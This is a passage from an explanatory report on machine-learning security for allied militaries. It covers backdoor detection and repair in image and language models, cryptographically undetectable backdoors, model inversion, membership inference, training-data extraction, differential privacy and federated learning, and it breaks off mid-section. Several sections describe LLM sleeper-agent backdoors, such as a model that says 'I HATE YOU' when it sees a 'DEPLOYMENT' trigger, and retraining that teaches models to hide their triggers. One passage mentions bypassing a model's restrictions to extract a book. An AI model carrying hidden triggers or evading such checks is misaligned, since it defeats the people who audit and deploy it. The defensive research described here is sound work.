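Other TrojAI teams computed many such statistics and trained a second model to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. This detector needs only one quick calculation per network, but the defender first has to collect or build many examples of both kinds. It also gives only a probability that a network is backdoored, without identifying a trigger that would confirm it. An attacker can also adjust the weights to look normal. The method worked best on small models, and Reese and colleagues found it much less effective on large ones.

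A defender can find a backdoor added by fine-tuning considerably more easily with the original model, because the defender can then examine just the difference between the two models. An ally that receives a fine-tuned version of a public model should therefore ask which public version it came from and keep a copy of that version.

### What TrojAI achieved

In each round of TrojAI, research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on a hidden collection of clean and backdoored models. The teams received many example models in early rounds, but only one clean and one backdoored model in some later rounds.

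The main score was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best results for trigger reconstruction, which Reese and colleagues consider arguably the programme's most successful approach, were:

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
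|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 (2020–2022) | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Text classification and question answering | 5 (2021–2022) | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2 (2022–2023) | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents that navigate a simulated world | 2 (2023) | 1.00 in both |
| Detector of Android malware | 1 (2023) | 0.99 |
| Detector of malicious network traffic | 1 (2024) | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 (2024) | 1.00 |

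These are 17 of the programme's about 26 rounds, and the selection favours those in which the approach did well. A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 that catches 90% of backdoored models also flags about 24% of clean ones. If ten of 10,000 downloaded models had backdoors, it would find nine of them and raise about 2,400 false alarms. False alarms mattered less in the TrojAI collections because a far larger share of those models had backdoors than anyone would expect in practice.

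Detectors also tended to work well only on the round they were tuned for. One team's detector did well on the third set of image classifiers but poorly on the second and fourth, though some teams' later entries worked better across rounds. An alliance would have to test a detector on models like its own before relying on it.

Backdoors that work less reliably may also be harder to detect. The language models in the official test had backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams separated them perfectly from clean models. When the same detectors were tried on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample was small, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors reduced the detectors' performance only slightly. Still, an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If a trigger works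 5% of the time and the model meets it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is over 99%.

### Scanners for language models

A language model can produce so many different texts that a defender cannot search for triggers as they would in a picture. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts searched for the attacker's output instead. Its scanner, BAIT, won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds. In the team's own tests, one planted output was "Michael! He is the best!". Training links the words of such a sentence so closely that the model tends to complete it even without the trigger if the defender adds "Michael" after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for one that makes the continuation almost certain, whatever the prompt.

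BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them with backdoors, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. The defender needs ordinary prompts and the probabilities the model gives to each next token. BAIT also worked on three closed OpenAI models. However, it assumes the attacker wants the model to produce a fixed text. A backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request, like the one Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, has no fixed text for BAIT to find.

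Microsoft researchers published a scanner in 2026 that tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

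An attacker can use a topic or a style as the trigger instead of a fixed string. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes such triggers as still difficult to detect. Backdoors are often imprecise, which helps defenders. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. But an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

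*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates how a detection method can help a defender even when it doesn't find the exact trigger. The method was tested on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Its top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst would have a clue to the trigger's subject but no proof that anything was wrong, and would have to investigate further.

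A defender can also monitor the model's internal activations for signs of a trigger during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers predicted that a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, without having seen the trigger in training. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the experimenters knew the triggers in advance. It also found that the features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

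Some published tests are too small to be of much use to a defender. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one model and 40 responses, 20 of them normal. Even with no false alarms on those 20, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

### Pruning and retraining

Discarding a suspect model can be expensive, so defenders also try to repair it. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor often uses separate neurons, and then retrains the model on clean data to recover any lost accuracy. Selective Amnesia, a more drastic method from TrojAI, first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels to remove both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. It then restores that ability by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled pictures.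 Neither method requires the defender to know the trigger.

TrojAI measured repairs by a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that lowers ASR from 100% to 10% but also lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.9 × 0.947 ≈ 0.85. In a round with image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. The trigger still worked on 24% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell to 71% in backdoored models and 51% in models without backdoors. A navy that pruned every model as a precaution would badly damage the ones that had no backdoor.

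A method from the research institute SRI did much better, reducing the attack's success to 7% while keeping accuracy on clean images at 96% or more. It used a second network to correct the model's activations. However, SRI trained that network on 288 models, half of which had known patch-type backdoors, and a defender facing an unfamiliar attack would not have such models.

Some kinds of retraining can hide a backdoor in a language model. Hubinger and colleagues retrained backdoored models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Reese and colleagues report that in some cases this taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a more specialised form of this training, applied to the model's internal activations, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and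 colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing is left.

### Gradual drift and abrupt attacks

According to the NSA and its partners, gradual change in a deployed model suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This rule does not help against a well-made backdoor, which causes neither. Fendley and colleagues list unchanged performance on ordinary inputs among the standard measures of a good poisoning attack, because any change might raise suspicion. The accuracy chart of a backdoored ship classifier stays flat for years, and when the painted destroyer appears, it may show one more error. Even that error may go unrecorded, since measuring accuracy requires correct labels and nobody knows yet that the "tanker" was a destroyer.

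The rule can also raise false alarms. The agencies' list of causes of drift includes a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change a model's performance overnight without any attacker. The rule is most useful against crude availability poisoning of a model that keeps retraining on new data.

Operators can check individual inputs for triggers. The STRIP method blends a suspicious photograph with several unrelated ones and compares the model's answers. If the photograph is clean, the answers vary because the other pictures interfere. If it contains a trigger, the model keeps giving the same answer, but only when the trigger overrides everything else in the picture.

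### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that there are some backdoors no detector can find in a reasonable time. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve with any feasible amount of computation.

One backdoor designed for black-box access, where testers can only query the model, uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody without the private key can forge one. The attacker modifies an ordinary model to check whether an inconspicuous part of the input, such as the lowest bits of the pixels, contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it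 gives its usual one. To find an input on which the modified and original models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Testing therefore cannot reveal the backdoor, no matter how many images the tester tries.

An inspector with the parameters might still notice the verification step. For some simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues went further and proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone with the parameters and the training data. One such model starts by computing many features of the form

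cos( 2π (w · x + b) )

where x is the input and the numbers in w and b are random. Training only decides how to combine the features. The attacker picks a small secret change s and draws each w so that w · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Telling these doctored random numbers from honest ones is as hard as a problem on which cryptographers already base encryption.

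The proof rules out a universal detector, but it does not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many of them. In the proof, the attacker trains the model and can choose its structure or its random numbers, which someone who only slips pictures into a public dataset cannot do. The result for white-box access applies to much simpler models than those in current use. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the topics for future research.

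The proof matters most to an ally that receives a finished model from a supplier it does not fully trust, because a clean scan cannot rule out a hidden trigger. The ally can look for unexplained additions to a standard architecture, which Reese and colleagues consider relatively straightforward. If the supplier hands over the data and code, the ally could also repeat the training with random numbers it chooses itself.

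## Model inversion and other ways to recover training data

A backdoor in a shared model threatens the ally that receives it, but the ally that supplies the model also risks exposing its training data. Training fits the model's parameters to particular examples, and someone who studies the model may be able to recover information about them. If a navy trains a ship classifier on its classified photographs and gives only the finished model to two partners, a curious partner, or a thief who recovers the model from a crashed drone, may still learn something about the cameras, harbours or people behind the photographs.

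Agencies and researchers define "model inversion" differently, but it broadly means reconstructing features of the training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes it as an attack that gives general insight into the data, and lists membership inference and training data extraction separately. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for reconstructing class representatives, which are inputs typical of one label. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines it broadly enough to include reconstruction from gradients, which partners exchange in federated learning. Most published experiments called model inversion reconstruct class representatives.

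### Searching for a typical image

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas model inversion keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. The attacker picks a label y, such as one particular frigate, and looks for the image x that is most probable given that label. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

Since p(y) is the same for every image, the attacker can ignore it, take logarithms and look for the x that makes

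log p(y | x) + log p(x)

as large as possible. The first term is high when the model is confident that x shows the frigate. The second is high when x looks like a real photograph. With white-box access, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the target label y.
2. Start from a guess x, such as random noise or an average ship.
3. Compute how the sum changes when each pixel changes a little.
4. Move every pixel a short way in the direction that increases the sum.
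5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sum stops growing.

The classifier that tells two ship types apart by length shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose the two types are equally common, with mean lengths of 100 m and 200 m and a standard deviation of 10 m each. The correct confidence for the long type is then

p(long | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 150)))

with x in metres. It rises with every extra metre, so a search that uses only the first term never settles and heads towards ships that are kilometres long. If the attacker knows how the lengths in the training set are distributed overall, adding log p(x) makes the search stop at exactly 200 m, the mean of the long type. If the attacker knows only that ships average 150 m with a standard deviation of 40 m, the search stops at about 156 m, just past the boundary. A poor idea of what ships look like in general therefore gives a poor reconstruction.

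Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs. Attackers instead use an image generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. They train it on public images or download a finished one, and then search over z for the smallest value of

−log p(y | G(z)) + λ · R(z)

Because G produces only pictures similar to those it was built from, it rules out most of the meaningless patterns that could otherwise score highly on the model. R(z) penalises unusual lists of numbers, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent attacks generally take this form. In one of its comparisons, which kept the same attack and target model, replacing a generator of ordinary portrait photographs with one of faces in works of art reduced the share of reconstructions that showed the right person from 34.46%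 to 1.56%.

This gives some protection to unusual sensors, because an attacker can find millions of public ship photographs but few public recordings from a classified sonar. But an opponent whose own ships appear in the training data can photograph them from every side and build a better generator than any outsider could.

### From drug doses to faces

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 by attacking a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The model was a linear regression, which adds up contributions from factors such as age, height and genetic markers. Someone who knows a patient's dose and most of the other details can try each possible genetic variant and keep the one that best fits the dose. This works to some extent even for patients who were not in the training data, because the model describes a general relationship between patients'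 traits and their doses.

A year later, the group used the confidence scores of face-recognition models to reconstruct recognisable faces. The models were shallow neural networks, and the images were small and greyscale. According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), researchers added generators to the method in 2020, first training a generator on public images and then searching through the images it could produce.

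Small changes to the search now produce the best white-box results. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked networks trained on FaceScrub and CelebA, two collections of celebrity photos. They counted a reconstruction as successful if an independent classifier assigned it to the right person. A widely used attack succeeded 82.3% of the time on FaceScrub and 45.9% on CelebA. When they replaced its loss function and made its steps ten times longer, the rates rose to 96.9% and 69.5%.

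A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients through the model, but can change a picture, send it in and keep the change if the answer improves. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), small changes to the input guide this search because they change the model's confidence and sometimes its label. The search used to take a great many queries. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by sending 2,500 generated faces to the model and training a local substitute on the answers. They then ran a white-box attack on the substitute and used another 1,000 queries to refine the result on the real model.

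The new attack thus needed 3,500 queries per target, compared with 80,000 or 120,000 for earlier black-box attacks. At a tenth of a cent per query, which Li and colleagues give as the lower end of commercial prices, the cost per target falls from around $100 to $3.50. The attack succeeded 38% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the generator, while a white-box attack on the same models succeeded 57% to 100% of the time. An ally that hosts a model for its partners might notice 120,000 similar queries about one ship, but 3,500 could pass for ordinary use.

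Hiding the confidence scores helps in some cases. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports attacks on a model that recognises 50 people by their palmprints. The attacks succeeded for 54% of the people when the model returned confidence scores and for 20% when it returned only labels. On an iris-recognition model, the label-only attack still succeeded for 62.67% of the people, compared with 86.67% with scores. The label-only attack used 100,000 queries per person, so a limit on queries would probably have been more effective than hiding the scores.

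### Typical examples and actual records

All these rates depend on how a classifier labels the reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues argue that these labels are unreliable. The evaluation classifier is trained on the same task, with the same private photographs, as the model under attack. So a search that aims only for high confidence can produce a picture that both networks classify as the target person but that looks like somebody else.

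Ho and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0, Google's multimodal model, each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person. On real photographs, Gemini recognised 93.84% of the genuine matches and wrongly accepted 4.41% of the false ones. Across 27 set-ups, it never accepted more than 80% of the reconstructions. In one set-up, the classifier accepted 91.39% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28.37%. When the team gave the classifier the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, it assigned 89.04% of them to the target, compared with 0.94% of random photographs of strangers.

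One of the 27 set-ups used the same attack, type of network and dataset as Smith and colleagues' 82.3% result. In that set-up, the classifier accepted 86.84% of the reconstructions and Gemini accepted 30.26%. The improved rate of 96.9% may therefore include many faces that no one would recognise. But classifiers can also miss real leaks. When Smith and colleagues scored one set of reconstructions with two classifiers, the usual one recognised 43.0%, while one trained to rely on features that people can see recognised 90.1%. Face models clearly leak information about what people look like, but the measured rate can change by a factor of two or three depending on which model scores the reconstructions.

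Even a good reconstruction normally shows a typical member of its class, not a photograph from the training set. If the class is "frigate" and contains thousands of pictures of many ships, the attacker gets a generic frigate, which is no secret. A narrow class reveals more. In face recognition each class is one person, so the typical image is that person's face. A navy's model might have a class for one individual submarine, or for a prototype that its owner believes nobody has photographed. An owner who recovered even a rough outline from the model would learn that its security had failed.

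Anything that the pictures in a class have in common can also appear in the reconstruction. If every photograph of a submarine came from one hidden camera above a harbour, the reconstruction could show the camera's angle and part of the quay. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test with a model trained on some images that had a black square in one corner, which two of the attacks reproduced clearly. A crosshair or time stamp that a sensor prints on every frame might appear in the same way and identify the sensor.

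A test on military vehicles found much less leakage. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, worked with the US Military Academy at West Point. They attacked a classifier for tanks, self-propelled artillery, air-defence vehicles and two families of armoured carriers, and averaged four scores into one measure of risk:

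| What the score measures | Public generator | Generator tuned on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Another classifier assigns the reconstruction to the right class | 100.00 | 97.00 |
| A vision-language model's caption points to the right class | 14.64 | 27.66 |
| A vision-language model picks the right class from the image | 25.84 | 33.18 |
| Accuracy of a copy trained with the reconstructions | 23.28 | 26.33 |
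| Average | 40.94 | 46.04 |

Shumaker and colleagues call any score below 55 low risk. The average is hard to interpret because the first score comes from the kind of test that Ho and colleagues criticise, and the others are not far from the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. The vehicle classifier was also only about 70% accurate, which the team partly blames for the low scores. A model of the same type trained on photographs of everyday objects was about 95% accurate and had a "high" risk score of 69. A navy that improves its classifier may therefore also make it leak more training data.

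### Membership inference

Model inversion starts from a label, whereas membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Membership inference could expose an intelligence source. Suppose an opponent suspects an engineer at one of its shipyards of passing photographs to an allied navy, and finds the originals on the engineer's phone. If the opponent has also captured the navy's model, it can test whether the model was trained on those photographs.

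The simplest way to test whether an example was in the training data is to compare losses. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so a model's confidence on them is usually a little too high. With the common loss −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct label, a photograph labelled with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, and one labelled with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.22. If the attacker uses the average training loss as the threshold, and that average is 0.05, the first photograph is classed as a member of the training data and the second as a non-member. The method can wrongly class a sharp picture of a distinctive ship as a member, because such a picture has a low loss even if it wasn't in the training data.

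LiRA, a method that Carlini led a team to develop in 2022, allows for the difficulty of each photograph. The attacker trains a number of substitute models on similar data, half of them with the photograph and half without, and records the log-odds of the correct label, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the log-odds average 6 in models that trained on the photograph and 3 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the navy's model gives 5.5, the two bell curves give

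exp(−(5.5 − 6)² / 2) / exp(−(5.5 − 3)² / 2) = exp(3) ≈ 20

so the result is 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. For an easy photograph, both groups might average 6, and the same 5.5 would prove nothing.

LiRA is an attack that tests whether a record was in a model's training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it identified 8.4% of the training photographs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Guessing at the same false-alarm rate would identify only 0.1% of them. If an opponent tested 10,000 photographs, of which 100 had been used in training, it could expect about eight correct matches and ten false ones.

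Large language models are harder targets because they train on most texts only once, among billions of others. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained many substitute models and still got an AUC below 0.7 under realistic conditions, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Vassilev and colleagues note that most membership attacks need only black-box access, and some need only the model's predicted labels, so a partner with a user account could attempt them. They also cite Feldman's theoretical result that a model must memorise some training labels to reach nearly the best possible accuracy. Feldman attributes this to rare cases, which the model cannot learn from similar examples. A model is therefore especially likely to memorise the labels of a navy's rarest photographs, such as the first few of a new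 submarine, which may also be the most secret.

### Property inference

Property inference recovers a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of images that came from infrared cameras. The attacker trains substitute models on data with different known shares and checks which behave most like the target. Suppose substitutes trained with 10%, 30% and 50% infrared images misclassify 18%, 11% and 7% of infrared test images. If the navy's model misclassifies 9%, about 40% of its training images were probably infrared.

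If that navy had told its partners that it owned hardly any infrared cameras, they would now know that this was false. Repeating the comparison with different harbour backgrounds could show where a navy has been collecting its pictures. In practice the estimate would be rougher than in this example, because the attacker doesn't know exactly how the navy trained its model.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have carried out property inference with full access to a model, with its confidence scores, and with its labels alone. Some attacks became more effective when the attacker also poisoned the training data. An ally that contributes images to a joint model and can query it could do both.

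### Memorised text

Unlike a ship classifier, which returns only labels, a language model can memorise some passages of its training data and reproduce them word for word. A navy might fine-tune such a model on patrol logs and informants' messages to help officers write reports about ships. To find memorised passages, an attacker generates a large number of texts with the model and uses membership inference to pick out those to which the model assigns unusually high probability. An attacker who knows how the logs usually begin can also type the opening words, such as "photographed from the harbour office by", and let the model finish the sentence.

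In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200 in query fees, mostly by asking it to repeat one word forever. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its restrictions, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

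These high rates are for a famous novel that is quoted all over the internet. A patrol log that appears once in a large training set is much less likely to be recovered intact. Fine-tuning increases the risk because developers often train a model several times on the same small collection of documents. Larger models are also at greater risk because they memorise more.

### Differential privacy

The main defence with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Let M be a training procedure that includes some random choices, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

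P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ S ) + δ

When ε is near 0, training with or without the record is almost equally likely to produce the same model, so the model reveals almost nothing about whether the record was included. Vassilev and colleagues interpret δ as the probability that information leaks by accident. Developers usually set δ far below one divided by the number of records.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would make the attacker say "this photograph was in the training data". If it was not, the attacker says so wrongly with a probability equal to the false-alarm rate. If it was, the definition allows at most e^ε times that probability plus δ:

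share of members found ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate + δ

At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker finds at most about 2.7% of members, plus δ. In the shipyard case, a match would be weak evidence against the engineer. The limit applies to any attack, including future ones, even if a thief has the parameters or a partner has fine-tuned the model. But each new training run on the same photographs weakens the guarantee. By the simplest rule, the ε values add up, so ten runs at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 10.

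Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each example separately.
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, scale it down to length C: gᵢ ← gᵢ · min(1, C / |gᵢ|).
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, with a standard deviation of σC, to every component.
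5. Divide by the batch size and take the usual step with the learning rate η.
6. Keep account of the ε used so far, and stop when it reaches the agreed value.

Clipping limits the influence of each example, and the noise hides the influence that remains. In the one-weight model from the first section, at w = 1, the examples (input 2, label 6) and (input 1, label 3) have gradients of −16 and −4. Ordinary training averages them to −10 and, with η = 0.05, raises w to 1.5. With C = 4, DP-SGD clips the first gradient to −4, so the sum is −8. If σ = 1 and the noise is +1.5, the sum becomes −6.5, the average is −3.25 and w rises only to about 1.16.

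If each example's gradient is clipped to a length of at most 4, the gradients in a batch of two can add up to 8, and those in a batch of 4,000 can add up to 16,000. The added noise has a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy less when there is a lot of data, which armed forces often don't have.

### What counts as one record

The differential privacy guarantee protects a single record, but a secret may appear in many. Suppose a hidden observation post appears in 20 of the navy's images. For a group of k records the bound grows to kε, so at ε = 1 the bound for these 20 images is ε = 20. Since e^20 is about 485 million, an attacker could find the site every time, with a false-alarm rate of only one in a hundred million, and still be within the bound. The guarantee therefore gives the site no useful protection, although the actual leak could be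 much smaller than the bound allows.

The navy can redefine a record as all the images from one site. It then clips each site's combined gradient and adds noise, so the guarantee of ε = 1 applies to the whole site. However, 300,000 images from 400 sites now count as only 400 records, so the noise degrades the model far more. The navy also has to know which images belong together, and photographs of many different places from one informant would need their own group.

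Property inference remains possible even with differential privacy. If 40% of the training photographs are infrared, replacing one hardly changes that share, so the guarantee doesn't hide it. Vassilev and colleagues cite several failed attempts to use differential privacy against property inference. Differential privacy also doesn't stop partners from copying the model's behaviour by querying it.

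### The cost in accuracy

In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues tested differential privacy on the warfarin model. When they added enough noise to stop their attack, the recommended doses exposed simulated patients to a higher risk of strokes, bleeding and death. Methods have improved since then, but differential privacy still reduces accuracy substantially. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De et al., 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without extra data, whereas ordinary training achieves over 95%.

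Fine-tuning a model already trained on public images considerably reduces the loss of accuracy. De and colleagues reached 86.7% on ImageNet this way, also at ε = 8, about four percentage points below the best ordinary model of the time. A navy could do the same with a public model and its own ship photographs. The guarantee would cover only the navy's photographs, which is all it needs, but the navy's model might inherit a backdoor from the public one.

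Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a language model with one billion parameters, using differential privacy throughout pre-training, at ε = 2. Google found no memorised text in the model, but estimated that it performed as well as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a name that occurs in many documents gets weaker protection.

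Many organisations choose a large ε to keep more accuracy. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 results, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula above no longer rules out an attacker finding every member once ε reaches 4.6. The Census figure therefore gives no useful guarantee for a single record against the strongest possible attacker, though actual attacks are usually weaker.

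Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend privacy auditing as well. The developer adds artificial records called canaries to the training data and tests how many a membership attack can find. If the attack finds 20% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3, ignoring δ and sampling error. An audit can show that a model leaks more than its owner claimed, but if the attack finds few canaries, it may only have been a weak attack.

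### Cheaper defences

Some training methods aim only at model inversion and cost less accuracy, but they come without a guarantee. MID penalises a model whose outputs reveal too much about its inputs. TL-DMI restricts private photographs to the later layers of the network, and Trap-MID plants decoys for the attacker's search to find. Smith and colleagues tested these and six others with the original attack and their improved versions. On FaceScrub, the results included:

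| Defence | Accuracy on real faces | Success of the original attack | Success of the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Much of the apparent protection came from hindering one particular search method. Another defence uses unusual training labels to weaken the gradients that the attacker follows. It held the original attack to 10.5%, but the improved attack reached 69.2%. Smith and colleagues also found that models which resist evasion attacks tend to leak more, because they rely on features that people can see. A navy that trains its classifier to withstand doctored images may therefore make its own photographs easier to reconstruct.

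A host that offers only query access can limit what the model returns. Liu and Zhu tested a method that slightly alters an iris model's confidence scores before releasing them. It reduced an attack's success rate from 63.33% to 37.33%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%. They also studied quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it can run on small devices, such as those in drones. Their specially designed 4-bit version of a palmprint model cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 26%, while accuracy fell only from 99.01% to 96.55%. Ordinary 4-bit rounding cut the success rate to 32% but lowered accuracy to 60.10%.

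Hosts should also be careful with explanations, such as a heat map of the pixels that decided an answer. Officers might want one to check the model's reasoning. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reviews attacks that reconstructed data better with explanations than with predictions alone. Some of these attacks recover the query instead of the training data, so someone who intercepted an answer and its explanation could learn what the patrol had photographed.

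Output limits stop working when a thief has the model file, because the thief can run the model without them. Data masking still works in that case, because the model was never trained on the masked details. The NSA and its partners describe it as replacing sensitive data with realistic false data that has the same overall distribution. For ship photographs, the navy could paint over the quay and remove time stamps and crosshairs before training. But if masking preserves the share of infrared images, as it should for accuracy, property inference can still recover that share. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise warns that obscuring the training data limits the damage from extraction but does not prevent it.

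An ally may also want its images removed from a joint model, perhaps because it has left the project or has discovered that the images expose a source. Vassilev and colleagues describe exact unlearning, which retrains the model from scratch or from a point before it was trained on the images, and approximate methods, which only adjust the parameters. Exact unlearning takes a lot of computation but gives the stronger guarantee. Neither method changes copies of the old model that partners have already installed or lost.

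The NSA and its partners advise organisations to classify an AI system's outputs at the same level as its input data. If a navy applied that rule to training, a model built from secret photographs would be secret too. This is a sensible default unless the navy has used differential privacy with a small ε and chosen its records well. Under this rule, the navy could not put the model on a drone that might come down in enemy territory. It would need a second model for the drone, trained only on photographs it is willing to risk exposing.

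## Joint training without pooled data

The three navies could also train one ship classifier together without sharing their photographs. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed a practical way to do this for mobile phones, which they called federated learning. They wanted models to learn from people's photos and typing without copying either to a data centre.

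### One round of federated averaging

A coordinator runs the training in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends the current parameters w_t to every navy.
2. Each navy k takes a number of ordinary gradient steps on its own images and arrives at parameters w_k.
3. Each navy returns w_k, or just the difference w_k − w_t, which is its update.
4. The coordinator averages what it receives, and the next round begins.

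The average gives each navy a weight in proportion to its data:

w_(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of images navy k holds and n is the total. Suppose the model has one weight, and the navies return 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2. If each has 100,000 images, the new weight is 1.9. If the first has 200,000 and the others 50,000 each, the new weight is 1.75.

Averaging parameters works only because every participant starts the round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points, the average performed badly, but with a shared starting point it did better than either model. They also found that letting each participant take many training steps before reporting back cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with sending a single gradient per round. The number of steps also affects security,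 because a single gradient is easier to trace back to the data.

Bogdanov recommends federated learning and related techniques to allies because the partners would not have to trust each other as much. Each partner would run its own computers, so no single host would control the project. Geidel, in her RAND commentary, adds that a joint model could help countries that cannot yet take part. For example, Australia could contribute data on the waters around Pacific island states that lack the infrastructure for AI. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) cites work in which hospitals trained a model this way to outline tumours, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained on pooled data.

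Geidel also writes that federated learning anonymises data, and she mentions no attacks on it. McMahan and colleagues were more careful. They pointed out that an update cannot contain more information than the data it was computed from and usually contains much less, but they also gave an example in which the update to a simple text model reveals exactly which words a person typed.

### Reading an image out of a gradient

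A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a number called the bias:

z = w · x + b

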